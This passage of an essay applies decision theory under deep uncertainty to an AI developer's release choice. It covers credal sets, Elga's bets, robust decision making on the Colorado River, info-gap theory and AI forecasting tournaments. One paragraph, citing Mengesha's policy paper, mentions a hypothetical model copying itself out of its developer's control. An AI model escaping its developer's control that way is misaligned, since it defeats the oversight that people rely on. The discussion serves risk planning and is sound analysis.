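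The rules would give different results if the developer added a fourth option, such as selling the model only to businesses, that gained 75 if the safeguards held and lost 500 if they failed. Full release beats this option when the chance of failure is below about 4.8%, and staged release beats it when the chance is above about 3.4%. The fourth option is therefore never the best, so it isn't E-admissible. But it is maximal, because no single rival beats it over the whole range of probabilities.

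Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a reason to side with Levi in such cases. A lottery that chose full release 40% of the time and staged release 60% of the time would give the developer an average result of 76 if the safeguards held and −448 if they failed, which is better than the business-only option either way. This argument works for someone willing to randomise. But a board would find it hard to explain to the victims of a failure that a lottery had chosen full release, and a board that refuses to randomise has some reason to keep considering the business-only option.

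Troffaes also points out that under either of these rules, people who narrow their credal set by learning more never end up with more permitted options. When the whole set lies between two switching points, as a range of 5% to 40% does, maxmin, E-admissibility, maximality and ordinary expected utility all lead to the same choice, so it matters which rule is used only when the range crosses a switching point.

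### Choosing with no probabilities at all

Suppose the advisers cannot agree on any limits, and the chance of failure could be anything from 0 to 100%. All three options are E-admissible and maximal, because each is best somewhere in the range. Maxmin becomes an older rule, maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. These are −1,000 for full release, −80 for staged release and 0 for holding, so the developer holds the model back.

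The statistician Abraham Wald, whom Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, thought this kind of rule was generally reasonable when the probabilities are unknown or do not exist. But a developer that follows it considers only the worst outcomes. If a staged release would gain a million units when the safeguards worked and lose one unit when they failed, the developer would still have to hold back the release.

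Savage discussed a different rule, minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The chooser looks for the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

| Option | Regret if safeguards hold | Regret if safeguards fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Staged release | 40 | 80 | 80 |
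| Hold | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The developer therefore chooses staged release. This rule seems more sensible than maximin because it counts lost benefits as well as harm. However, its result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone suggests rebuilding the safeguards from scratch, which would lose 200 units if the old ones were sound and gain 50 if they were not. This raises the best result after a failure from 0 to 50, so the largest regret for staged release rises to 130. The largest regret is still 100 for holding, and it is 300 for rebuilding. Under this rule the developer should now hold, even though the only change is the addition of a plan it rejects.

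| Rule | Chance of failure between 1% and 10% | No limits on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Staged release | Hold (same as maximin) |
| E-admissibility | Full or staged release | Any of the three |
| Maximality | Full or staged release | Any of the three |
| Minimax regret | Does not use the range | Staged release |

Without any limits on the probability, the decision depends on which rule is chosen. A developer that wants to release a model can cite minimax regret, and a critic who wants it withheld can cite maximin. Neither rule explains the choices people made about Ellsberg's urn, where the paired bets have the same best and worst payoffs and the same regrets. His subjects knew that a third of the balls were red and used that knowledge. Ellsberg thought that people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates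 suggest, without expecting the worst.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a credal set with more than one member. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow:

- **Bet A.** You lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B.** You win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, you will learn nothing about the weather in between, and you care only about money. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. You may have good reason to take only one, but it would be foolish to reject both.

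People with a single probability of rain never make the mistake of rejecting both bets. They accept bet A if they think the chance of rain is below 60% and bet B if they think it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. Suppose instead that your credal set runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Under a permissive rule such as E-admissibility, you may reject bet A when it is offered and then reject bet B as well. A company could make the same mistake with two contracts on whether its safeguards will fail, if one department turned down the first and another turned down the second.

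Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45%. You would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at $45, but evidence too weak to justify 45% confidence in rain can't justify that price either. Another is to narrow your range each time you act, so that rejecting bet A would leave you with a range of 60% to 80%. Putting on a raincoat would then make you more confident of rain, even though your choice of coat isn't evidence about the weather.

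You could also plan to accept bet B if you reject bet A. Elga replies that rejecting bet A doesn't change what bet B pays or how likely it is to rain. If you care only about money, you face the same decision about bet B as someone who was never offered bet A, so you can't be obliged to accept it when that person is free to refuse.

This is the weakest part of Elga's argument. You know about both bets from the start, so you can compare whole plans. Rejecting both yields $5 less than accepting both whatever the weather, so every rule discussed here excludes it. Elga also needs the principle that a person's earlier choices affect what she should do now only through their consequences. That is plausible for a single bet, but companies budget for a year at a time partly because decisions that are each defensible can be indefensible together. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*,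 replies that Elga has not done enough to establish his principle about sequences of choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also think his assumptions are too strong, and argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. Levi went further and accepted that someone might rationally reject both bets, because he saw no duty to act on the same probability both times.

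Elga later conceded that one rule, maxmin, escapes his argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with showing that people who follow maxmin, and know they will keep following it, accept both bets. If you have accepted bet A, adding bet B guarantees you $5, whereas refusing it leaves you with a bet whose expected value could be −$5. If you have rejected bet A, you will reject bet B too and end up with nothing. Because you can foresee this, you accept bet A.

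However, maxmin has another drawback, which Elga mentions. People who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin has landed heads, and someone will shortly offer you $40 for it. The ticket is worth $50 on average, so you intend to refuse. Now suppose a friend has drawn a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black, and wants to tell you whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the chance of heads equals the share of red balls. If they don't, it equals the share of black balls. Either share might be close to zero, so whatever your friend said, you would look at the worst case and sell for $40. You can foresee this, so you would pay your friend up to $10 to keep quiet. A board that followed maxmin might similarly pay not to see a test result, which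 would be bad for an organisation that depends on finding its mistakes.

Even if Elga is right, his conclusion would not help a board decide between 3% and 5%. He says that a rational person has one precise probability, but he allows that different people may rationally have different ones on the same evidence. The developers at 33.3% and 83.3% both meet his standard.

### When nothing is ruled out

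Credal sets have a more serious problem when they are very wide. People who admit how little they know may find that every option is permitted. Philosophers have discussed this mainly in connection with charity. A charity that protects children from malaria looks far better than one that grants wishes to children who are ill. But saving lives also affects population, politics and economic growth for centuries, and those effects could be good or bad and may be much larger than the benefit of saving those lives. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls cases like this "complex cluelessness".

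One response is to estimate the long-run effects as well as one can and choose the option with the highest expected value. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) quotes Greaves as saying that this response "may in the end be the correct one", though she suspects something deeper is going on and explores alternatives. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the response naive. His *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) applies the maximality rule to our ignorance of indirect effects. Under this rule, if some reasonable probabilities favour the malaria charity and others favour its rival, neither is ruled out. He argues that this conflicts with many of the priority rankings proposed by effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can.

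More recent discussion also considers unawareness, the problem that some possibilities haven't occurred to anyone. *Brief notes on key limitations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out "unknown crucial considerations", meaning facts we haven't discovered that would overturn our assessment. Some people argue that, because of unawareness, no action has an impartial justification over any other. This argument depends on imprecise probabilities, so anyone who accepts Elga's conclusion can reject it. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post named after Elga's paper, does so. But Elga argues only that we must have a precise number for the effects we have overlooked, which doesn't make that number any better informed.

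Even a small amount of unawareness changes the result of the release example. Suppose the developer keeps its range of 1% to 10% for the known kind of failure, but admits a chance of up to 10% that something unforeseen will happen. In that case, either kind of release would lose 500 units and holding would still yield nothing. If both chances are at their upper limits, staged release has an expected utility of 0.9 × 46 − 0.1 × 500 = −8.6, and full release does worse. Holding is now best under at least one probability in the set, so Levi and Walley would permit all three options. The 10% and 500 figures are invented, and a board could challenge them. But if a board won't put any limit on the unforeseen, it can't use either Levi's or Walley's rule to exclude any option.

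A release decision is still easier than a choice between charities judged by their effects over centuries, because a board can usually predict something about the next few months and will get some evidence of how it did. If it also tries to account for its decision's effects on the long-run development of AI, it is as clueless as Mogensen's donor. Leaving those effects out makes the problem manageable, but it assumes that they are small or cancel out.

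### Permitted and unrefuted

A maximal option is much like an unrefuted plan. In both cases, people eliminate options without ranking the rest. Full and staged release both survive in the example, but their survival is no reason to prefer one to the other. In both methods, a new idea can also eliminate an old plan. Holding is permitted when the only alternative is full release, because holding is better near the top of the range. Holding is eliminated once somebody suggests staged release, just as a critical rationalist might reject it once there was a better solution.

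But a critic can refute a plan without comparing it to a rival, for example by pointing out that nobody can take back a published copy of a model. To show that an option is not maximal, the critic needs a rival option, payoffs for both and a range of probabilities. This makes the method harder to apply, but it also exposes the critic's assumptions. With a range of 1% to 10%, the objection that nobody could undo a failure does not eliminate full release, because full release is still the best option at the low end. Staged release does eliminate holding, because it is better at every point in the range.

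More criticism of plans generally leaves fewer of them unrefuted, whereas criticism of the limits of a credal set widens the set and can make rejected options permissible again. For example, someone who persuades the board that the chance of failure could be 60% makes holding permissible again without refuting staged release. A board that welcomes every doubt about its probabilities therefore needs a standard for deciding which doubts to take seriously, much as a critical rationalist has to decide which objections count.

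Choosing among the surviving options requires a further rule, and decision theorists have been more willing than critical rationalists to propose one. Levi first removes options that are not E-admissible and may then compare the rest by how badly they could turn out. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines two standards in a similar way, applying both to a single credal set. Choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if the first option's lowest expected utility is at least as high as the second's. In the release example, the developer can defend staged release over holding by the objective standard, because staged release has at least as high an expected utility under every probability in the developer's range. It can defend staged release over full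 release only by the subjective standard, and a board member who thinks the chance of failure is 2% could reasonably disagree.

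## How do planners test options without forecasting the future?

A board that cannot agree on a probability, or even a range of probabilities, can still find out which conditions would make each of its plans fail. Analysts who advise governments on water and climate have developed methods that run each plan through many simulated futures. They then look for the plan that meets a stated minimum standard over the widest range of conditions, an approach they call robust satisficing.

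### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed the best-known method, Robust Decision Making, at RAND around the turn of the millennium. It extends two older techniques that Mogensen and Thorstad describe. In scenario planning, people write detailed stories about two or three possible futures and plan for each. In assumption-based planning, they look for the assumptions that would bring a plan down if they were false. With a computer, analysts can examine thousands of futures, including many that nobody would have thought to write a story about. They proceed roughly as follows:

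1. They build a simulation that links actions and outside conditions to results.
2. They propose several plans, together with the people who have to decide.
3. They set a plausible range for each condition they can't pin down, and combine values from these ranges into a large set of futures.
4. They run every plan through every future and record how well it does.
5. They search for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it works.
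6. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, or invent a new one, and run the simulation again.

In an early application in 2000, David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should cut greenhouse gases with a carbon tax, with subsidies for energy-saving technology, or with both. They simulated a population of energy users whose choices affected the economy and each other's later choices. Some quantities were well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialization. For others, such as the effect of energy prices on growth, the analysts had only a range. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent a space too large to cover, and the analysts compared the policies by their regret in each future. Using both policies could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and if the technology either became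 more productive at scale or people learned about it by using it. Finally, the analysts searched the rest of the space for counterexamples. The result shows what a government would have to believe to prefer one policy to another, without predicting which future will occur.

### Testing plans for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. The rules for running its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge of the dams, compared possible replacements in its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). The Bureau had paid for research into better river forecasts since 2004, but the forecasts had improved little. It also said that its earlier probabilistic projections had hidden the real risks and so contributed to poor protection against the drought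 that began in 2000.

The agency's method appears in the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), whose title abbreviates "decision making under deep uncertainty". For each plan, the analysts counted the share of futures in which it met a goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, because the dam can no longer generate power if the water falls below 3,490 feet. They then used an algorithm to find the river flow below which each plan was likely to miss the goal. The final study used 400 futures, with these results:

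| Plan | Lake Powell stays above 3,500 ft | Lake Mead stays above 975 ft | Ten-year average flow at which Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum operational flexibility | 94% of futures | 77% | 8.1 or less |
| Enhanced coordination | 81% | 74% | 9.3 or less |
| Preferred plan | 58% | 72% | 10.1 or less |
| Supply driven (cuts shared pro rata) | 35% | 81% | 12.5 or less |
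| Basic coordination | 19% | 62% | 11.9 or less |
| No action | 4% | 32% | 19.6 or less |

The river's flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year over the driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, so the supply-driven plan would probably fail in conditions that have already occurred. The preferred plan would probably fail only in a decade about 15% drier than any on record.

Maximum operational flexibility, the plan that protected Lake Powell best, keeps water in the reservoirs by making large cuts in deliveries to farms and cities. The agency preferred its own plan because it judged that it struck a better balance. The simulation showed how much water users would lose under each plan, but people still had to decide how much loss to accept to protect the lake.

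The public helped revise the plans through an online version of the agency's simulation. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies, and their work helped shape the maximum-flexibility plan. University of Colorado Boulder's *Colorado River Basin Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* describes another source of strategies, an algorithm that generates thousands of ways to run Lake Mead and retests them against different supplies and demands. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, reported that saving water in cities and on farms consistently helped in such tests, as did removing salt from groundwater.

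### Criticism by computer

Critical rationalists should find much of this familiar. The analysts treat a plan as a conjecture, try hard to make it fail, and use the failures to improve it. They start by looking for a decade dry enough to make the plan fail, rather than by estimating how likely such a decade is.

However, a critical rationalist rejects a plan when one serious objection stands, and every plan for the Colorado fails in some of the 400 futures. If one bad future were enough to refute a plan, the agency would have had no plans left. Planners therefore count or compare the failures and decide how many they can accept. This helps them choose when every option has a flaw, a problem that critical rationalists have not solved. But it means that surviving 94% of the tests counts in a plan's favour, which Miller would not allow.

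Critics can also object to what the simulation leaves out. The 400 futures differ in how much water flows down the river, so running more of them would not reveal a disaster that began with a crack in a dam. The analysts also assume that water will move through the reservoirs as it has in the past, an induction that few people would question. A simulation of attackers probing an AI model's safeguards would rest on much less reliable assumptions.

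### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory needs less computing. An "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly. A planner starts from a best guess and works out how wrong that guess could be before each option stops being good enough. The option that stays good enough under the largest error is the most robust.

Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, a long attack on the theory, gives the formula for the robustness of an option d:

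α*(d) = max { α ≥ 0 : r(d, u) ≥ r_c for every u in U(α, ũ) }

Here u is the unknown quantity and ũ is the best guess at it. U(α, ũ) is the set of values within a distance α of the best guess, r(d, u) is the result of option d if the true value is u, and r_c is the worst result the planner will accept. The planner widens the set around the best guess until some value in it gives an unacceptable result. The option's robustness is the distance α at which this happens.

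Suppose the developer in the release example has a best guess of 2% for p, the chance that the safeguards fail, and requires an expected utility of at least 20. Full release meets that standard if 100 − 1100p is at least 20, so p can be as high as 80/1100, or about 7.3%. Staged release meets it if 60 − 140p is at least 20, so p can be as high as 40/140, or about 28.6%.

| Option | Expected utility at the best guess | Highest acceptable p | Robustness |
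|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 78 | 7.3% | 5.3 percentage points |
| Staged release | 57.2 | 28.6% | 26.6 percentage points |
| Hold | 0 | None | Never meets the standard |

Full release looks better by 20.8 units if the best guess is right, but staged release can tolerate an error about five times as large. Ben-Haim stresses this trade-off and says that the outcome people predict from their best knowledge has no robustness to errors in that knowledge. If the developer required all 78 units from full release, the plan would fall short if p were even slightly above 2%.

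Which option is most robust also depends on the minimum standard. If the developer required more than about 54 units, full release would become the more robust option. If it required only a non-negative expected utility, holding would be the most robust, because it yields zero whatever p is, while staged release yields less than zero when p exceeds 42.9%. Someone could therefore choose a standard to get the answer they want, so a board should set the standard before anyone does the calculation.

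Ben-Haim has a second measure, "opportuneness", for people who hope for a windfall. It is the smallest error in the best guess that would make one possible. Full release would yield 90 units if p were about 0.9%, only 1.1 points below the best guess, while staged release can never yield more than 60.

### What if the best guess is bad?

Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory since the 2000s. He mainly objects that planners who use it explore outwards from their best guess and stop at the first failure, so they learn nothing about conditions further away. Under deep uncertainty the best guess may be little better than a random guess, and then there is no reason to think the truth lies near it. He also says the theory reinvents the "radius of stability", which engineers have used for decades to measure how well a system withstands small disturbances.

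The release example doesn't show the problem, because staged release meets the standard of 20 at every value of p at which full release does, so it is at least as robust whatever the best guess is. But suppose the unknown quantity is how long attackers will take to get past the safeguards, and the best guess is 10 weeks. One plan pays for intensive monitoring and meets the standard if they take between 6 and 14 weeks, after which the monitoring costs too much. A cheaper plan needs at least 8 weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and works for any longer time. The first plan can tolerate an error of 4 weeks either way and the second an error of only 2, so the first ranks higher under info-gap theory. Yet if attackers could take anything up to a year, the second plan works over 44 weeks of that range and the first over only 8.

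Ben-Haim argues that info-gap analysis doesn't require planners to know the worst case or to have reliable probabilities. This helps when nobody knows where the range of possibilities ends. A developer that used maximin over every possible p would have to withhold the model, but with info-gap theory it can set a standard and choose staged release. Sniedovich replies that the robustness formula is itself a kind of maximin, since it uses the worst result within each distance from the best guess. He is right about the mathematics, but the developer can still reach a different decision because it compares distances rather than worst possible losses.

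This does not answer the objection about distant possibilities. A defender could say that people usually have some evidence for their best guess, so large errors are less likely than small ones. That defence is reasonable when the claim is true, but it relies on a judgement about probability. Without that judgement, a developer with a poor best guess would do better to examine the whole range, as the analysts on the Colorado tried to do.

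### Signposts and triggers

Planners can also cope with a bad guess by planning to change course. An adaptive plan has signposts, which are facts that somebody monitors, and triggers, which are values at which people take a step they agreed on beforehand. Analysts can test the whole plan, including the changes of course, in simulated futures.

The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced such a plan on 21 August 2026. It limits how officials can run the reservoirs until 2036, but they will write the detailed rules for about two years at a time. If they project that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, they must consult about further measures. The result of that consultation isn't fixed in advance, so the plan is flexible, but water users can't be sure what will happen in a crisis.

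Lempert presents Robust Decision Making partly as a way to build consensus. Four years of talks among the seven Colorado River states had not produced an agreement, and Greenberg Traurig's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that the new framework soon led to a legal dispute. People who agree about when a plan fails can still disagree about who should give up water to prevent that failure.

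A developer could add a trigger to staged release, such as suspending access after the first confirmed breach. Suppose monitoring for breaches reduces utility by 5 and stopping early halves the loss from a failure. The option would then gain 55 if the safeguards held and lose 45 if they failed, for an expected utility of 55 − 100p. At the best guess of 2%, the trigger would lower expected utility from 57.2 to 53, but the option would meet the standard of 20 up to a failure probability of 35% instead of 28.6%.

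The calculation assumes that the trigger works in time. Officials can measure a reservoir as it falls over months, but a user can get past a safeguard and copy dangerous instructions within an hour, perhaps unnoticed. Triggers therefore help most with failures that start small, and do little about a catastrophe that comes without visible warning.

### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

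Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as a general standard for rational choice. They don't think its track record can justify it, because planners have used it only recently and mostly for policies whose effects will take decades to appear. So they ask whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

Robust satisficing is appealing because a plan that is best according to someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. Mogensen and Thorstad think a similar objection applies to E-admissibility and maxmin, because one or two of the probabilities the evidence allows can decide the result, whatever the rest imply. Someone who follows robust satisficing considers how large a share of those probabilities make each option acceptable.

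They compare this to an election in which every probability in the set has a vote. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed a rule under which each voter chooses only its favourite option. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which voters support every option they find good enough. An advantage of approval voting is that similar options don't take votes from each other. Suppose the developer gives equal weight to every value of p between 1% and 10%. Full release is the favourite for about 35% of these values and staged release for about 65%, so staged release wins under Starr's rule. But if there are two versions of staged release, each slightly better than the other for half of the values that favour staged release, they get about 32% each, and full release wins. With approval voting and a standard of 20, both versions of staged release get every vote and full release gets about 70%.

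This argument works only if the standard is fixed. Lempert and his colleagues usually call a plan satisfactory if its regret is small, but by that standard, as with minimax regret, adding an option can change which of the others ranks highest. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially when the danger is a catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe, but if nothing could have prevented it, nobody's choice would have produced any regret.

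Another problem with a fixed standard is that an option may meet it and still be worse than another option in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robust satisficing only as a first filter and removing such options afterwards. They are also unsure whether planners need a minimum standard at all, since other voting methods work without one and might be better than approval voting. Their caution seems right, because a minimum standard is useful when a board knows what it must avoid but otherwise discards information about how good each option is.

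### Do probabilities come back in?

The main objection is that planners who say "most futures" are using probabilities without admitting it. In the voting example, the developer gave equal weight to every value of p between 1% and 10%. If the weights represent how likely each value is to be correct, the developer is an ordinary Bayesian whose credence is the average of those values, 5.5%.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. If the evidence doesn't support any single probability, then the members of a credal set are not rival candidates for the correct one, and the weights don't measure how likely each is to be correct. They aren't sure this will convince people, because planners often describe the true probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that true probabilities exist. The reply fails when planners count futures, because exactly one future will happen, so giving each of 400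 futures the same weight looks very much like giving each a probability of 1 in 400.

In the Colorado study, the agency combined four ways of generating future river flows because none was clearly the best, according to Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025). It intended the resulting collection to reveal conditions that lead to trouble, not to predict flows. The 94% figure therefore isn't the chance that a plan will succeed. Every percentage would have been lower if the analysts had included more very dry decades.

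Some of the rankings would have stayed the same, though. Maximum flexibility protects Lake Powell down to a flow of about 8.1, while the preferred plan does so only down to about 10.1. To the extent that these flows decide whether a plan fails, maximum flexibility succeeds in every future in which the preferred plan does, so it ranks at least as high whatever mixture of futures the analysts choose. That conclusion requires no probabilities, and the same is true of staged and full release with a standard of 20. Other rankings are less secure. The supply-driven plan protects Lake Powell in more of the 400 futures than basic coordination does, but basic coordination can withstand a slightly drier first decade.

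Planners still use probabilities when they choose among options. The agency preferred a plan that it knew would probably fail if the flow averaged 10.1 or less, and it defended the choice by calling that failure "reasonably unlikely" over the next ten years. This is a probability judgement based on past frequencies, since the agency's reason was that no decade on record had been so dry. In the same document, the agency warns that the ten years ending in 2026 will probably be the driest on record, with an average flow of about 11.5.

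So the objection is correct, but less serious than it seems. Without probabilities, planners can test plans, find out how they fail and sometimes rank them. But to choose between a safer plan and a cheaper one, they have to judge whether the conditions that break the cheaper plan are likely enough to justify the extra cost. That question is much narrower than what the river will do, and people can check their answers against records and debate them. Bayesians could use the same method to find out which probabilities matter before estimating them.

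### Proposals for AI policy

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI developers and governments should plan in this way. People who forecast before acting tend to either get stuck disagreeing about the forecast or trust it too much. Developers already have internal thresholds at which they strengthen safeguards, but Mengesha thinks these are too narrow because they deal with one type of hazard at a time and barely cover what other organisations would do if prevention failed. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of the developer's control but fails to improve itself, which would leave everyone unsure how serious the situation was.

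His main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of dangerous scenarios, chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan setting out what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

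Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know where the threshold for disaster is, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. He thinks AI companies are in a similar position and that each would do more if it knew what the others intended. The experiments make this plausible but don't test it, and a registry would show companies each other's intentions but not where the threshold is.

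Others have proposed a simulation in which policy groups could test their plans for AI. General software for this and the developers' internal thresholds already exist. But nobody appears to have built a working version of the proposed registry or simulation, or to have used Robust Decision Making for an actual decision to release an AI system.

The simulation would be the harder of the two to build. On the Colorado, analysts had flow records going back to 1906 and broadly agreed on how water moves through the reservoirs, so most of their uncertainty was about how much water would arrive. People who study AI disagree about how a disaster would happen. A developer could still simulate a narrow question, such as how quickly its staff would have to detect a breach for staged release to stay above the minimum standard. It might learn that the plan fails if detection takes more than two days,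 and it could then run a drill to see whether its staff can detect a breach in that time.

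## How good are probability forecasts about AI?

A developer that has worked out what would make a staged release fail still has to judge how likely those conditions are. It could ask forecasters and check their track record. Since 2022, researchers have collected enough resolved forecasts about AI to show where the probabilities have been useful and where they have been wrong.

### How to score a forecast

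The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a new model will pass a coding test by December, and a 20% chance that a rival company will release its model first. The model passes, and the rival doesn't release first. The first forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the second (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04, for an average of 0.065. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

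Squaring the error gives people a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a squared error of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%.

The score combines calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, with discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, of which five happen:

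| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| Boris | 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 20% for the other five, of which one happens | 0.16 |
| Carla | 60% for the five that happen, and 40% for the five that don't | 0.16 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't separate the events at all. Boris is also perfectly calibrated and separates them fairly well. Carla separates them perfectly but is much too timid, because everything she calls 60% likely happens. For forecasts grouped like these, the average Brier score is the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus a term for how unpredictable the events were:

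- Boris: 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16
- Carla: 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.16

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall rate of 50%. The last term is 0.5 × 0.5 for everyone who answers these ten questions.

Carla's fault is easier to fix, since anyone who notices her timidity can adjust her numbers. The last term also means people shouldn't compare scores from different sets of questions. If one event in a hundred happens, a person who says 1% every time will score 0.0099 without knowing anything about the individual events.

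### What the Good Judgment Project showed

The best evidence that people can forecast world events comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from 2011 to 2015. The project competed in a tournament run by the American intelligence services' research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for several hundred questions about politics and economics, most of which had an answer within a year. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them brief training in probability. They called the most accurate 2% or so "superforecasters".

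Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says in *Not So Fast* that teams consistently did better than individuals in its randomised trials.

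In these results, people gave one-off events, such as a particular election, probabilities that were informative and that others could check. This is a problem for the view that such probabilities are meaningless.

But the project tested only certain kinds of question. The organisers needed answers quickly, so it provided no evidence about forecasts for 2100. Several hundred questions are also far too few to check whether events given a one-in-ten-thousand chance happen about that often. And although the events were one-off, most resembled earlier ones, such as past elections and wars. A forecaster who starts from how often similar events happen and then adjusts for the details of the case has no obvious starting point for an event without precedent.

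### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

In 2022, a group that included Tetlock tried to extend these methods to threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October and brought together superforecasters and experts on these threats. Participants could win money for persuading one another. The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead to agreed estimates, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it did not.

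The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert put the risk about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did, after months in which each group could read the other's reasons. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

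Nobody can score those estimates yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with what the 169 participants expected. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
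|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. How badly the four forecasts did together depends on how correlated the outcomes were. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But progress that raises one of these scores tends to raise the others. If the outcomes overlapped as much as the forecasts allow, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four forecasts. So the table is better evidence of one large mistake about the speed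 of AI progress than of four separate mistakes.

The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, so they did not simply doubt all new technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard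 deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The most important result for extinction forecasts is that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. If the best short-run forecasters had mostly agreed about the risk, we would have had some reason to believe them, but as it stands we can't use track records to choose between high and low estimates.

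### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

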